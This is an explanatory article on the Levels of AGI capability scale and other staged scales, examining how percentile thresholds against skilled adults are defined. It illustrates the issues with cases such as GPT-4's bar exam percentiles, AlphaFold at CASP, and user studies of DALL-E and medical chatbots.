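# Levels of AGI and other staged scales of AI capability: how they are built, and the problem of ranking AI by percentiles of skilled adults

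## Why AI capability is described in levels

A staged scale of AI capability sorts AI systems into ordered levels. Researchers turned to such scales because test results could not settle recurring disputes over whether a given system was artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means, roughly, an AI system about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks, but people disagree about the exact threshold. A group at Google DeepMind posted the best-known scale, Levels of AGI, in 2023. It grades a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (the range of tasks it does that well). Its middle levels are set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the skill in question.

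### The quarrel over a yes-or-no term

The term AGI became popular among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, in an interview for Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, traces it to frustration with projects such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Some researchers thought the field had put too much effort into single tasks, and they wanted a name for the original goal of a broadly capable machine. The term did not come with a test for whether a machine had reached that goal. This mattered less while every system was plainly far from it, but became a problem with chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can attempt almost any written task, some well and others badly.

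In October 2023 Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, and Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in the magazine *Noema* that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Within about a week the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, dismissed this as another premature announcement. Much of the dispute was about what should count as AGI rather than what the chatbots could do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the chatbots invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but didn't think these flaws disqualified them. Because the only possible answers were "yes" and "no", there was no way to record partial agreement.

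One reason such disputes persist, according to Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart in *Unsocial Intelligence*, is that the competing definitions of AGI contain incompatible values and assumptions, so choosing one is partly a choice about what matters. Some governments' AI strategies and policies also refer to AGI, and Mitchell told Scientific American that a different definition could change how those policies apply.

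Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) first posted *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* on 4 November 2023, a few weeks after the *Noema* essay appeared. They revised it three times in the first half of 2024 and presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) as a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting an experiment (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, *Position*). A further revision in September 2025 renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", so most earlier writing about the scale uses "Virtuoso".

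### What nine definitions got right and wrong

Morris and colleagues start from nine existing definitions of AGI or something close to it. Four of these definitions show most of the problems with treating AGI as a yes-or-no question.

The oldest is the Turing test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange written messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The machine passes if the judge can't. Morris and colleagues object that language models already pass some versions of the test, and that passing may depend more on how easily people are fooled than on what the machine can do. The test is also a poor measure of capability because a pass doesn't show whether the machine can write a contract or debug a program.

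OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Morris and colleagues credit this definition for being much closer to something one could check and for leaving aside how the system works inside. But they object that it omits abilities without a clear market price, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence. It also encourages people to wait until a system is actually used in the economy before calling it AGI, and law or public opinion may delay that use long after the system can do the work.

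Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who co-wrote the Levels paper, helped to popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s. He used it for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The Levels of AGI build most directly on this definition. Morris and colleagues point out that it does not specify which tasks or which people count. A chess program that beats a casual player but loses to a grandmaster is at human level or below it, depending on which player it is compared with.

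In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived. They emphasized generality, since that year's chatbots could discuss almost any topic, in many languages, and pick up new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that AGI requires generality but argue that it also requires performance, which a model lacks if it writes code and does mathematics unreliably. They rated the same chatbots "Emerging AGI", the lowest level above no AI on their scale, which partly supports both those who said AGI had arrived and those who said it had not.

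Morris and colleagues also discuss five other definitions. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" requires a conscious machine, but there is no agreed test for consciousness. Mark Gubrud, who used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, compared machines with the human brain in complexity and speed, but close imitation of the brain has contributed little to today's successful systems. Murray Shanahan, a researcher in cognitive robotics, stressed the ability to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can, and Morris and colleagues keep that emphasis on learning. Marcus proposed a set of concrete challenges, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires robotics. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving a system $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the realism of that task but find it narrow,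 and they worry about a machine that pursues only profit.

### Six principles for a better definition

From this review Morris and colleagues draw six principles that a useful definition of AGI should satisfy.

1. Judge capabilities, not processes. A tester then needs only the system's results, and questions about consciousness or human-like thought drop out of the measurement.
2. Judge both generality and performance. One score cannot do this, because a high average may come from excellence at a few tasks or from adequacy at many.
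3. Count cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but do not require physical ones. Metacognitive abilities include learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. The restriction means that slow progress in robotics does not hold down the rating of a system that works through a screen.
4. Judge potential, not deployment. If a system can do a job under test conditions, that suffices, and nobody has to wait until an employer has hired it out or a regulator has approved it.
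5. Prefer tasks with ecological validity, which means tasks that resemble what people value and do in real life. Otherwise testers drift towards whatever is easy to score automatically.
6. Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint. Measurement can then record partial progress.

The second and sixth principles produced the scale's grid of levels, with performance on one axis and generality on the other. The other four govern how to test for those levels, and the fourth and fifth can support different ratings. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, "Expert" at its single task, but add that in practice it may be only "Competent" because most users cannot write the prompts that bring out its best work. The fourth principle supports the higher rating. Following the fifth, they ask for benchmarks that measure what users actually get, which supports the lower one.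 Anyone who reports a level therefore also has to say how hard the testers worked to get the best out of the system.

The fifth principle also answers a common complaint about testing AI on human examinations. Mitchell points out that a machine with a good score on the bar exam or the SAT, the American college admission test, may still be unable to do what a person with the same score could do. Examiners can usually assume that people who pass the bar exam have many abilities the exam never checks, but they cannot safely assume this of a machine.

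### The model: levels of driving automation

Morris and colleagues had a precedent for the sixth principle. In 2014, SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, issued a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels. The April 2021 version, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, divides the work between person and machine as follows.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
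|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most gives warnings or momentary emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | Stays ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions and handles its own failures | Rides as a passenger |
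| 5 | Does the same wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive | Rides as a passenger |

The model is attractive because it provides a shared vocabulary. According to *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary review, the standard was useful at first because it gave engineers common terms. Morris and colleagues credit the driving levels with making talk about policy and progress clearer, and they hoped levels of AGI would do the same.

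The analogy with the AI scale is limited, because an SAE level indicates who does the driving and does not rank the system among drivers. The plain-language chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) is organised around what the human in the driver's seat has to do. In the standard itself, SAE International describes the levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers work as names, and warns against inferring that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and no set of tests can conclusively verify the assignment. A Level 3 system remains Level 3 if its user falls asleep, and a Level 5 system does not automatically drop to Level 4 if it meets one road it cannot handle.

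The Levels of AGI depend on two features that the SAE engineers disclaim for their own levels. "Expert" is supposed to be better than "Competent", and a system earns the label through its results, whatever its maker intended. The SAE precedent therefore supports the idea that numbered stages can organise a public discussion, but not that anyone can measure the stages, since the SAE levels never had to be measured.

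A second difference, which favors the AI scale, is that Morris and colleagues put breadth on its own axis, so a program that excels at one task cannot be mistaken for a system that does many. For simplicity, SAE International uses a single series of numbers for both how much of the driving a system does and the range of conditions in which it can do it. This can be misleading, because driverless airport shuttles on closed tracks have counted as Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that copes with mixed traffic in bad weather is much harder to engineer.

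"Levels of AGI" also includes a six-step scale of autonomy, which resembles the SAE levels more closely than its capability scale does. It runs from "No AI", where a person does everything, to "AI as an Agent", where the system works on its own. The two scales are separate because people may choose to give a very capable system little independence.

### Benchmarks, baselines and two ways to read a score

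A scale that ranks machines against people uses terms from educational testing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets testers compare systems. A human baseline is a set of scores from people who did the same tasks. The baseline depends on which tools those people may use. Morris and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should perhaps be compared with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative.

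A percentile is the percentage of a reference population that scores below a given result. If 200 people take a test and 180 of them score lower than a machine, the machine is at the 90th percentile of that group. Its percentile is different from the percentage of questions it answered correctly, so it could have answered only half of them correctly if those 180 people answered fewer than half.

The two numbers reflect different ways of reading a score. A norm-referenced reading compares the test-taker with other test-takers, while a criterion-referenced reading compares the test-taker with a defined skill or body of knowledge. A race is norm-referenced, because a runner who comes third might have come thirtieth with the same time in a faster field. A driving test is criterion-referenced. *Criterion- and Standards- Referenced Tests*, a fact sheet from FairTest, an American group that campaigns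 on testing, uses this example and notes that everyone can pass if everyone knows the rules and drives reasonably well. Someone still has to set the pass mark, a decision FairTest regards as subjective.

The education researcher James Popham, in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), traces the distinction to the psychologist Robert Glaser. During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews. Places were limited, so it made sense to rank the candidates. Later he worked on teaching materials so effective that almost every student got almost everything right, and ranking the students then gave him almost no information. In 1963 he proposed reporting what each student had mastered. In Popham's example, a pupil who spells 90 per cent of the words on a test correctly may be at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spells.

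Popham insists that "criterion-referenced" and "norm-referenced" describe how a score is interpreted, not the test itself. With AI, too, a tester can use the same answers to report either that a model solved 90 per cent of the problems on a benchmark (criterion-referenced) or that it did better than 78 per cent of the people who tried them (norm-referenced). The middle levels in Levels of AGI rely on the second kind of report, which needs a human baseline.

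Morris and colleagues did not supply such data or propose a benchmark. They thought the job too complex for one paper and wanted other organisations and disciplines to take part. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, described the 2023 levels as a first step and said that a lack of empirical grounding still made it hard for researchers to communicate progress and for policymakers to govern it.

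## How the Levels of AGI grid rates a system

The grid has six rows for performance and two columns for generality. Morris and colleagues filled it with the examples below, all from 2023 or earlier. "None yet" means that no public system had reached that level at the time.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
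|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software; compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Jigsaw's detectors of toxic comments; Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant; PaLI; IBM's Watson; the best language models on some tasks | None yet |
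| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly; Imagen; DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue; AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold; AlphaZero; Stockfish | None yet; this cell is artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

SHRDLU, from the early 1970s, followed typed commands about toy blocks in a simulated world. Amazon Mechanical Turk is a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. PaLI answers questions about pictures, while Imagen, like DALL-E 2, generates them. AlphaGo plays Go, Stockfish plays chess, and AlphaZero taught itself both games as well as shogi. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins.

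Morris and colleagues call these placements approximations. They based them on published descriptions and their own experience with the systems, without testing Siri or Grammarly against a sample of people on the same tasks. They add that an unambiguous classification would need a standard benchmark.

### From single tasks to one level

Morris and colleagues don't write their rule out as a procedure, but their definitions imply one.

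1. Pick a cognitive task, such as writing a short essay in English.
2. Find adults who have the skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English.
3. Give them and the system the same task, and find the system's percentile among them.
4. Read off the level for that task. A system at the 93rd percentile, for example, is Expert at it.
5. Repeat this for many tasks. The system's overall level is the highest one that it reaches or exceeds on most of them.

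The last step sets the overall level at the highest one the system meets or exceeds on most tasks. A Competent AGI must therefore be at least Competent on most cognitive tasks, but may be Expert or Superhuman on some. Suppose testers use ten tasks, and a system is Emerging on six, Competent on three and Superhuman on one. Its overall level is Emerging. It would still be Emerging if it became Superhuman on the three tasks where it was Competent. But if it improved from the 45th to the 50th percentile on two of the tasks where it was Emerging, its overall level would rise to Competent, because it would be at least Competent on six of the ten.

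In that example, "most" means more than half, which is only one reading. Morris and colleagues would credit a system with a level if it passes the majority of a benchmark at that level, but not if testers can find "several" tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. They leave the exact pass mark as an open research question, though in a footnote they expect it to be a very high percentage, probably short of 100. A system that fails 30 tasks out of 100 therefore qualifies under the majority rule but probably not under the other two standards.

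The third principle in *Levels of AGI* makes metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills, a prerequisite for generality, but the paper's discussion of testing also leaves open whether a general system must always be able to do such tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports only the prerequisite. A system that does well on most tasks but can't learn a new one would pass a simple count of tasks but fail the prerequisite.

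### The chatbots of September 2023

Morris and colleagues applied the rule to the leading chatbots of September 2023, including ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2. They rated the chatbots Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. The chatbots' overall rating was therefore Level 1, Emerging AGI, and would stay there until they reached Competent on a broader set of tasks.

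Language models therefore appear in the grid twice, as Emerging in the general column and, for some tasks, as Competent in the narrow one. Some readers have mistaken the narrow rating for the overall one. For example, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and denied them any level of genuine AGI. The Decoder's headline, *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*, gives the correct rating.

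The label "Emerging AGI" can be confusing because it includes the term "AGI" but describes a level below what most people have meant by it. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI (Level 2) best matches many earlier definitions, including those of Legg, Shanahan and Suleyman. They match OpenAI's definition to Level 4. Of the definitions they place on the grid, only Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's is already satisfied at Level 1. Someone who says that a system "is AGI" could therefore mean Level 1, 2 or 4.

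The double entry also shows a weakness in the columns. A range of tasks can be wider or narrower by degrees, but the grid reduces generality to two options. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object to this because forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how narrow or how general it is. They propose six grades:

- G.0: no ability to perform a task in any domain
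- G.1: one specific task, such as a single game
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: several domains that call for different cognitive abilities
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains
- G.5: all of them

They put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo driverless car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. These grades separate a car from a Go program, which the original grid's two columns can't do. But they describe how well a system must do a task only with words like "master" and "successfully", so they would still need the original grid's performance thresholds.

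*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) keeps the grid but adds a column between narrow and general, for systems that combine general ability with expert performance in some fields. Its examples are MedPrompt and Med-Gemini, which adapt general language models to medicine. Under the original rule, such a system would get either a narrow rating, which leaves out its breadth, or a general rating, which leaves out its speciality.

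### A comparison group that changes with the level

The people a system is compared with change from level to level, so the rows aren't the equal steps they appear to be. Level 0 involves no comparison with people. A calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any person, so by its results it would be Superhuman at a narrow task, but Morris and colleagues put it at Level 0 because it isn't AI. This classifies it by the kind of program it is, which fits poorly with their own first principle of judging capabilities rather than processes.

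Level 1 (Emerging) is defined by comparison with an unskilled human. For translation from Japanese, this is someone who knows no Japanese, so almost any working program qualifies. The description "somewhat better than an unskilled human" also doesn't fit every program below Level 2 (Competent). A program at the 40th percentile of people who can translate Japanese is vastly better than an unskilled person, but it isn't yet Competent. It has to count as Emerging because there is no level between the two.

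Levels 2 to 4 compare a system with skilled adults, and Level 5 compares it with all humans. Morris and colleagues are not quite consistent about this, since they also write that percentiles at every level above Emerging refer to adults with the relevant skill. Widening the group to everyone makes little practical difference, because people without a skill rarely beat the best of those who have it. The bigger change is from beating 99 per cent of people to beating all of them. Testers can estimate the 99th percentile from a large enough sample, but to show that a system beats everyone, they need to compare it with the best person in the world, whom a sample will almost certainly miss.

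Summaries of the grid can easily omit the word "skilled". *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) describes the thresholds as the portion of people that a system outperforms, with Competent at over 50 per cent. Most people can't program, so on that reading a system that writes a few working lines of code is already Competent at programming. (The paper also calls AlphaGo superhuman, but the grid puts it at Level 4.) *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* deliberately drops the skill requirement and proposes one representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

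Morris and colleagues don't always stick to their own thresholds. They expect that a fully self-driving car, Level 5 on the SAE scale, would be Superhuman at its narrow task. But the SAE standard uses a typically skilled driver as its yardstick, which sounds more like Competent. In a footnote they concede that Virtuoso, Level 4 on their own scale, might fit, but they suspect that the public won't accept driverless cars as safe until they are Superhuman. They therefore base the higher rating on a prediction about what people will demand rather than on how well the car drives.

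### DALL-E 2 against people who can draw

The rating of DALL-E 2 has a similar problem. Morris and colleagues estimate it as Expert because its images are "of higher quality than most people are able to draw". They don't place it at Level 4 because it draws hands with the wrong number of fingers and produces illegible text. But Expert means the 90th percentile of adults who have the skill, so the system should draw better than at least nine in ten people who can draw. A system could draw better than most people in general and still draw worse than nearly every illustrator.

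In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) made a comparison closer to what the rule requires. They showed abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 non-artists, who imagined pictures based on the shapes and drew some of them. They gave the same shapes to a Stable Diffusion model that they had tuned on the human drawings. In one of two conditions, the model's prompt also included a human participant's idea. Then 255 people rated the drawings for qualities such as originality and vividness, without knowing who or what had made them.

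The artists had the highest average on the study's creativity score, 0.42 above the non-artists and 0.97 above the unaided model. The model did about as well as the non-artists when it had human ideas to work from, and clearly worse than everyone else when it did not. The study can't correct the rating of DALL-E 2, because it tested creativity with a different model and reported group averages instead of percentiles. But the model with human ideas looks roughly average beside non-artists and below average beside artists, so the choice of comparison group could easily determine whether it rates as Competent.

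The results also depended on the judge. When Rondini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate the same drawings, it gave higher scores all round, and the overall difference between human and machine images was no longer significant. The grid's rule doesn't specify who judges the work. This doesn't matter for chess, where the rules decide who won, but in drawing or essay writing a different judge can produce a different level.

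### AlphaFold and tasks that people hardly do

AlphaFold raises the opposite difficulty because there are hardly any skilled adults to compare it with. It takes a protein's sequence of amino acids and predicts the three-dimensional shape the protein folds into. Morris and colleagues rate it Superhuman because it does this better than "the world's top scientists".

Those scientists don't do the task in their heads. Pearce and Zhang (2021), in *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, describe it as a problem for computational modelling. In their history, the first published attempt, from 1969, comes closest to unaided human work. Researchers aligned one protein's sequence by hand with that of a similar protein whose structure was known, built a wire model of the known structure, and altered it to fit the other sequence. If the comparison is with people working without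 software, every reasonable prediction program of the past few decades is Superhuman, and AlphaFold gets the same label as much weaker programs.

The "Superhuman" rating makes more sense if AlphaFold2 is compared with scientists who use computers. Since 1994 such scientists have competed every two years in CASP, a blind test in which they predict protein structures that the organisers have not yet released. Its "human" groups are research teams that use software and apply their own judgement to the results. *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, compares methods on 87 targets from the 2020 round, using a score on which 1 is a perfect match. AlphaFold2 averaged 0.91, the two human groups in the comparison 0.74 and 0.71, and the best of the other automatic programs 0.70. On this evidence AlphaFold2 was well ahead of some of the strongest teams in the world, and "Superhuman"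 fairly describes its position in 2020.

Its successor, AlphaFold3, shows how such a rating can become outdated. By the 2024 round, every human group could use the AlphaFold3 server, as Elofsson (2025) notes in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*. Elofsson entered both the server's automatic predictions and a manual version, for which he ran the server more often and selected results by hand, but the manual version was not significantly better. The best groups did slightly better than the plain server when each group was judged by the best of its five submissions, and one of them predicted several protein complexes better than the server did. AlphaFold3 was at least as good as AlphaFold2 on proteins, but it no longer outperformed every group because they could all use it.

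A percentile on such a task therefore depends on which tools people may use and the year they take the test. Morris and colleagues also expect an ASI to do things no human can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, and say that this would outperform all humans by definition. Taken literally, that definition rates a program as Superhuman at interpreting whale calls even if it does only slightly better than chance. The grid can't separate a poor system from a good one on tasks that have no human scores.

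### Test results and what users get

All of these ratings describe what a system can do when someone uses it as well as possible. Morris and colleagues remark that DALL-E 2, Expert at its best, may be only Competent in practice, but their evidence is indirect. They cite user studies of prompting and online marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sell their prompts, which would hardly exist if everyone could write good ones.

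Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) directly compared DALL-E 2 with its successor in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. They asked 1,893 people to make at least ten attempts to recreate a target picture as closely as they could. Each person used DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge. A computer measured how similar the results were to the target.

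People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target picture than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they got only 51 per cent of the improvement. The other 49 per cent came from people changing how they wrote prompts once they saw what the better model could do. A tester who reuses old prompts on a new model would therefore miss about half of the improvement. Automatic prompt rewriting, which is meant to improve the pictures, removed 58 per cent of the improvement. That result may be particular to copying a picture, where added detail can easily be wrong, but it shows that a change to the interface can matter as much as a change to the model.

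People at all skill levels in the experiment also learned to write better prompts during a session that typically took 22 minutes, though they had instant feedback and the chance of a cash bonus. If most people can learn this that quickly, the gap between DALL-E 2's two ratings is partly due to users' lack of practice.

In medicine the gap can be much larger. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some had help from one of three 2024 language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

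| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with models, and was better at naming a relevant condition. In the conversations, users often left out symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent when they had the full description. Many users then left the correct suggestion out of their answer. They had trouble telling it from the wrong ones, since only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct.

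Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users would have predicted this. On questions in the style of medical licensing exams, the models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on topics where their users scored below 20. Language models playing patients did better than real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But the study is a strong reason to measure a deployed level by observing real users, rather than inferring it from a tested level or estimating it by simulation.

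Because a model's level varies across tasks, Morris and colleagues suggest listing the mixture of levels it reaches in its model card, a document in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits. The card for a chatbot of September 2023 would list Competent for short essays and simple coding, and Emerging for mathematics and factual accuracy. A lawyer or teacher could learn more from those four entries than from the overall rating.

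Such a list also avoids the dispute over what "most tasks" means, because nobody has to combine the entries. It can show combinations that a single level hides. Morris and colleagues worry in particular about a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before it is strong in ethical reasoning. The list could also include a second level for each task, measured with ordinary users. But every entry above Emerging still requires scores from people who have the relevant skill, and for most tasks somebody would first have to decide who those people are.

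## Who counts as a skilled adult

Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with adults who have the relevant skill, but they don't specify how much skill is enough. For English writing, the group includes both newspaper editors and people who can write a passable email, so a system could rank high in the whole group but low among editors. A percentile is therefore meaningless until the comparison group is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes a similar point about the phrase "better than the average human", which doesn't specify the humans, tasks, or conditions.

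### One bar exam score, four percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays. GPT-4 scored 298 (158 on multiple choice and 140 on the essays), above the most common pass mark of 270.

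Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of the "top 10 per cent" figure. OpenAI cited none, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. The best clue was a footnote in an early draft of a paper by Katz and colleagues, who had run the simulated exam. It referred to "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration". The best-known public charts came from Illinois, which had its own similar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

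Many people who fail the bar exam in July retake it in February. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took the exam in Illinois were repeating it. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile on the July 2018 chart.

Even the July group includes people who have failed before. They make up about 23 per cent of July test takers nationally, and they average 16 points lower than first-timers on multiple choice. No chart covered first-timers alone, so Martínez used a four-step method to estimate one.

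1. First-timers average 143.8 on multiple choice. Examiners scale the essay marks to have about the same average, so the average total is about 287.6.
2. Assume that the totals follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
3. Work out the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. Martínez used New York's pass mark and pass rate in the formula σ = (x − μ)/z. Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations between them on a normal curve with that pass rate.
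4. Find the share of the curve that lies below 298.

The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score is therefore about 0.3 standard deviations above the average first-timer's, at the 62nd percentile.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270. An estimated 31 per cent of first-timers score below 270, and 62 per cent score below GPT-4. So of every 100 first-timers, 69 pass, and 31 of those 69 do worse than GPT-4, which puts it at the 45th percentile. The paper's main results table gives this figure, but the abstract gives the 48th percentile. Another table lists the 48th percentile for a score of 300, so the 45th is probably the better figure for GPT-4's score of 298. Both figures put GPT-4 slightly below the typical person who passed.

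| Compared with | GPT-4 overall | Multiple choice | Essays | Total score needed for the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | Near 90th | 95th | 69th | 300 |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th | 320 |
| First-timers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | Just over 330 |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th | 340 |

The essay figures are the least certain. For the last row, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the essays, as if they had failed the whole exam. Someone can pass with 130 on the essays and 145 on multiple choice, so the 15th percentile is probably a little too low. But GPT-4's essay score may be too high. The lawyers who graded the essays compared them with sample answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guidelines, and they reported no training in bar exam grading. If the essays deserved nine points less, GPT-4 would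 be below the 5th percentile of people who passed.

On the Levels of AGI grid, the same overall score is on the edge of Expert when compared with the February group, Competent when compared with July test takers or first-timers, and just short of Competent when compared with people who passed. People who passed come closest to "adults who possess the relevant skill", so the last result is the one to use under the grid's rule. The choice of group matters less for the earlier GPT-3.5, which scored at or below the 2nd percentile in all four groups.

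Even the people who passed are an imperfect stand-in for lawyers. Martínez points out that the exam covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions. Candidates also have little professional reason to aim far above the pass mark, so a high rank among them is weaker evidence of skill than a high rank on a test where people try to score as high as they can. The essays are closer to a lawyer's daily work, and GPT-4 did worse on them than on the rest of the exam.

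### How the cut-off moves the levels

A system's level can depend heavily on how "skilled" is defined. Suppose that ability at some task follows a normal distribution among all adults, and that the best 20 per cent count as skilled. A system that scores one standard deviation above the average for all adults beats about 84 per cent of them, made up of the 80 per cent who aren't skilled and only about 4 per cent who are. This puts it at about the 21st percentile of skilled adults, which makes it Emerging, although it would be Competent if it were ranked against all adults.

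More generally, if a share s of adults is skilled, a system at percentile p of the skilled (written as a fraction) is at percentile 1 − s(1 − p) of all adults. For Competent, with s = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the result is 0.9, so a system must beat 90 per cent of all adults to match the median skilled one. That takes a score about 1.28 standard deviations above the general average. The table gives the score needed for each level in the same units.

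| Who counts as skilled | Competent | Expert | Exceptional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Top 20% | 1.28 | 2.05 | 2.88 |
| Top 5% | 1.96 | 2.58 | 3.29 |

The score needed for Expert when the comparison is with everyone is only enough for Competent when it is with the top 20 per cent. A system 1.5 standard deviations above the average would be Expert in the first row, Competent in the second and Emerging in the third, where it would do worse than every skilled adult.

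A narrower group also brings the levels closer together. The distance from Competent to Exceptional is 2.33 standard deviations when the group is everyone, but only 1.33 when it is the top 5 per cent. A system that improved at a steady pace would take longer to reach Competent against the narrower group, then pass through the remaining levels faster. Someone who tracked only the levels could wrongly conclude that its progress had suddenly sped up.

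Real groups don't match the model exactly, because nobody can pick out precisely the top 20 per cent. Selecting people by job title or diploma includes some of ordinary ability and leaves out some talented amateurs. For a group of the same size, this puts the Competent threshold between 0 and 1.28 standard deviations above the population mean.

### Deciding who has a skill

The rarer a skill is, the more adults a system must outperform to earn the same label. If one adult in 10,000 has a skill, a system that is Competent at it does better than all but one adult in 20,000. Testers also have trouble finding enough skilled people to compare it with. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, has a baseline from 24 people with directly related research experience who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University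 of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short review of it. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This sets a demanding standard, but it can't give a percentile. Even specialists may need this kind of preparation before they count as skilled at a particular task, and without it the AI would have had an easier group to beat.

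When almost everyone has a skill, such as recognising everyday objects, limiting the comparison group to skilled adults excludes hardly anybody. This leaves almost no one to compare with at Level 1, the lowest level, which refers to an unskilled human. The ratings can also look harsh. If 95 out of 100 adults answer every question correctly, a system that makes one mistake can't be above the 5th percentile, so it counts as Emerging despite a nearly perfect score.

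In many professions, skilled adults could be defined as those who hold a licence, which is public and easy to check. But licensing authorities set the line for their own purposes, and not always in the same place. A bar exam score of 268 is a fail in states that require 270, but could be a pass in a state with a lower mark. In 2020, because of the pandemic, Washington State let recent law graduates practise without taking the exam. A licence also shows only that someone met a minimum standard, perhaps decades ago.

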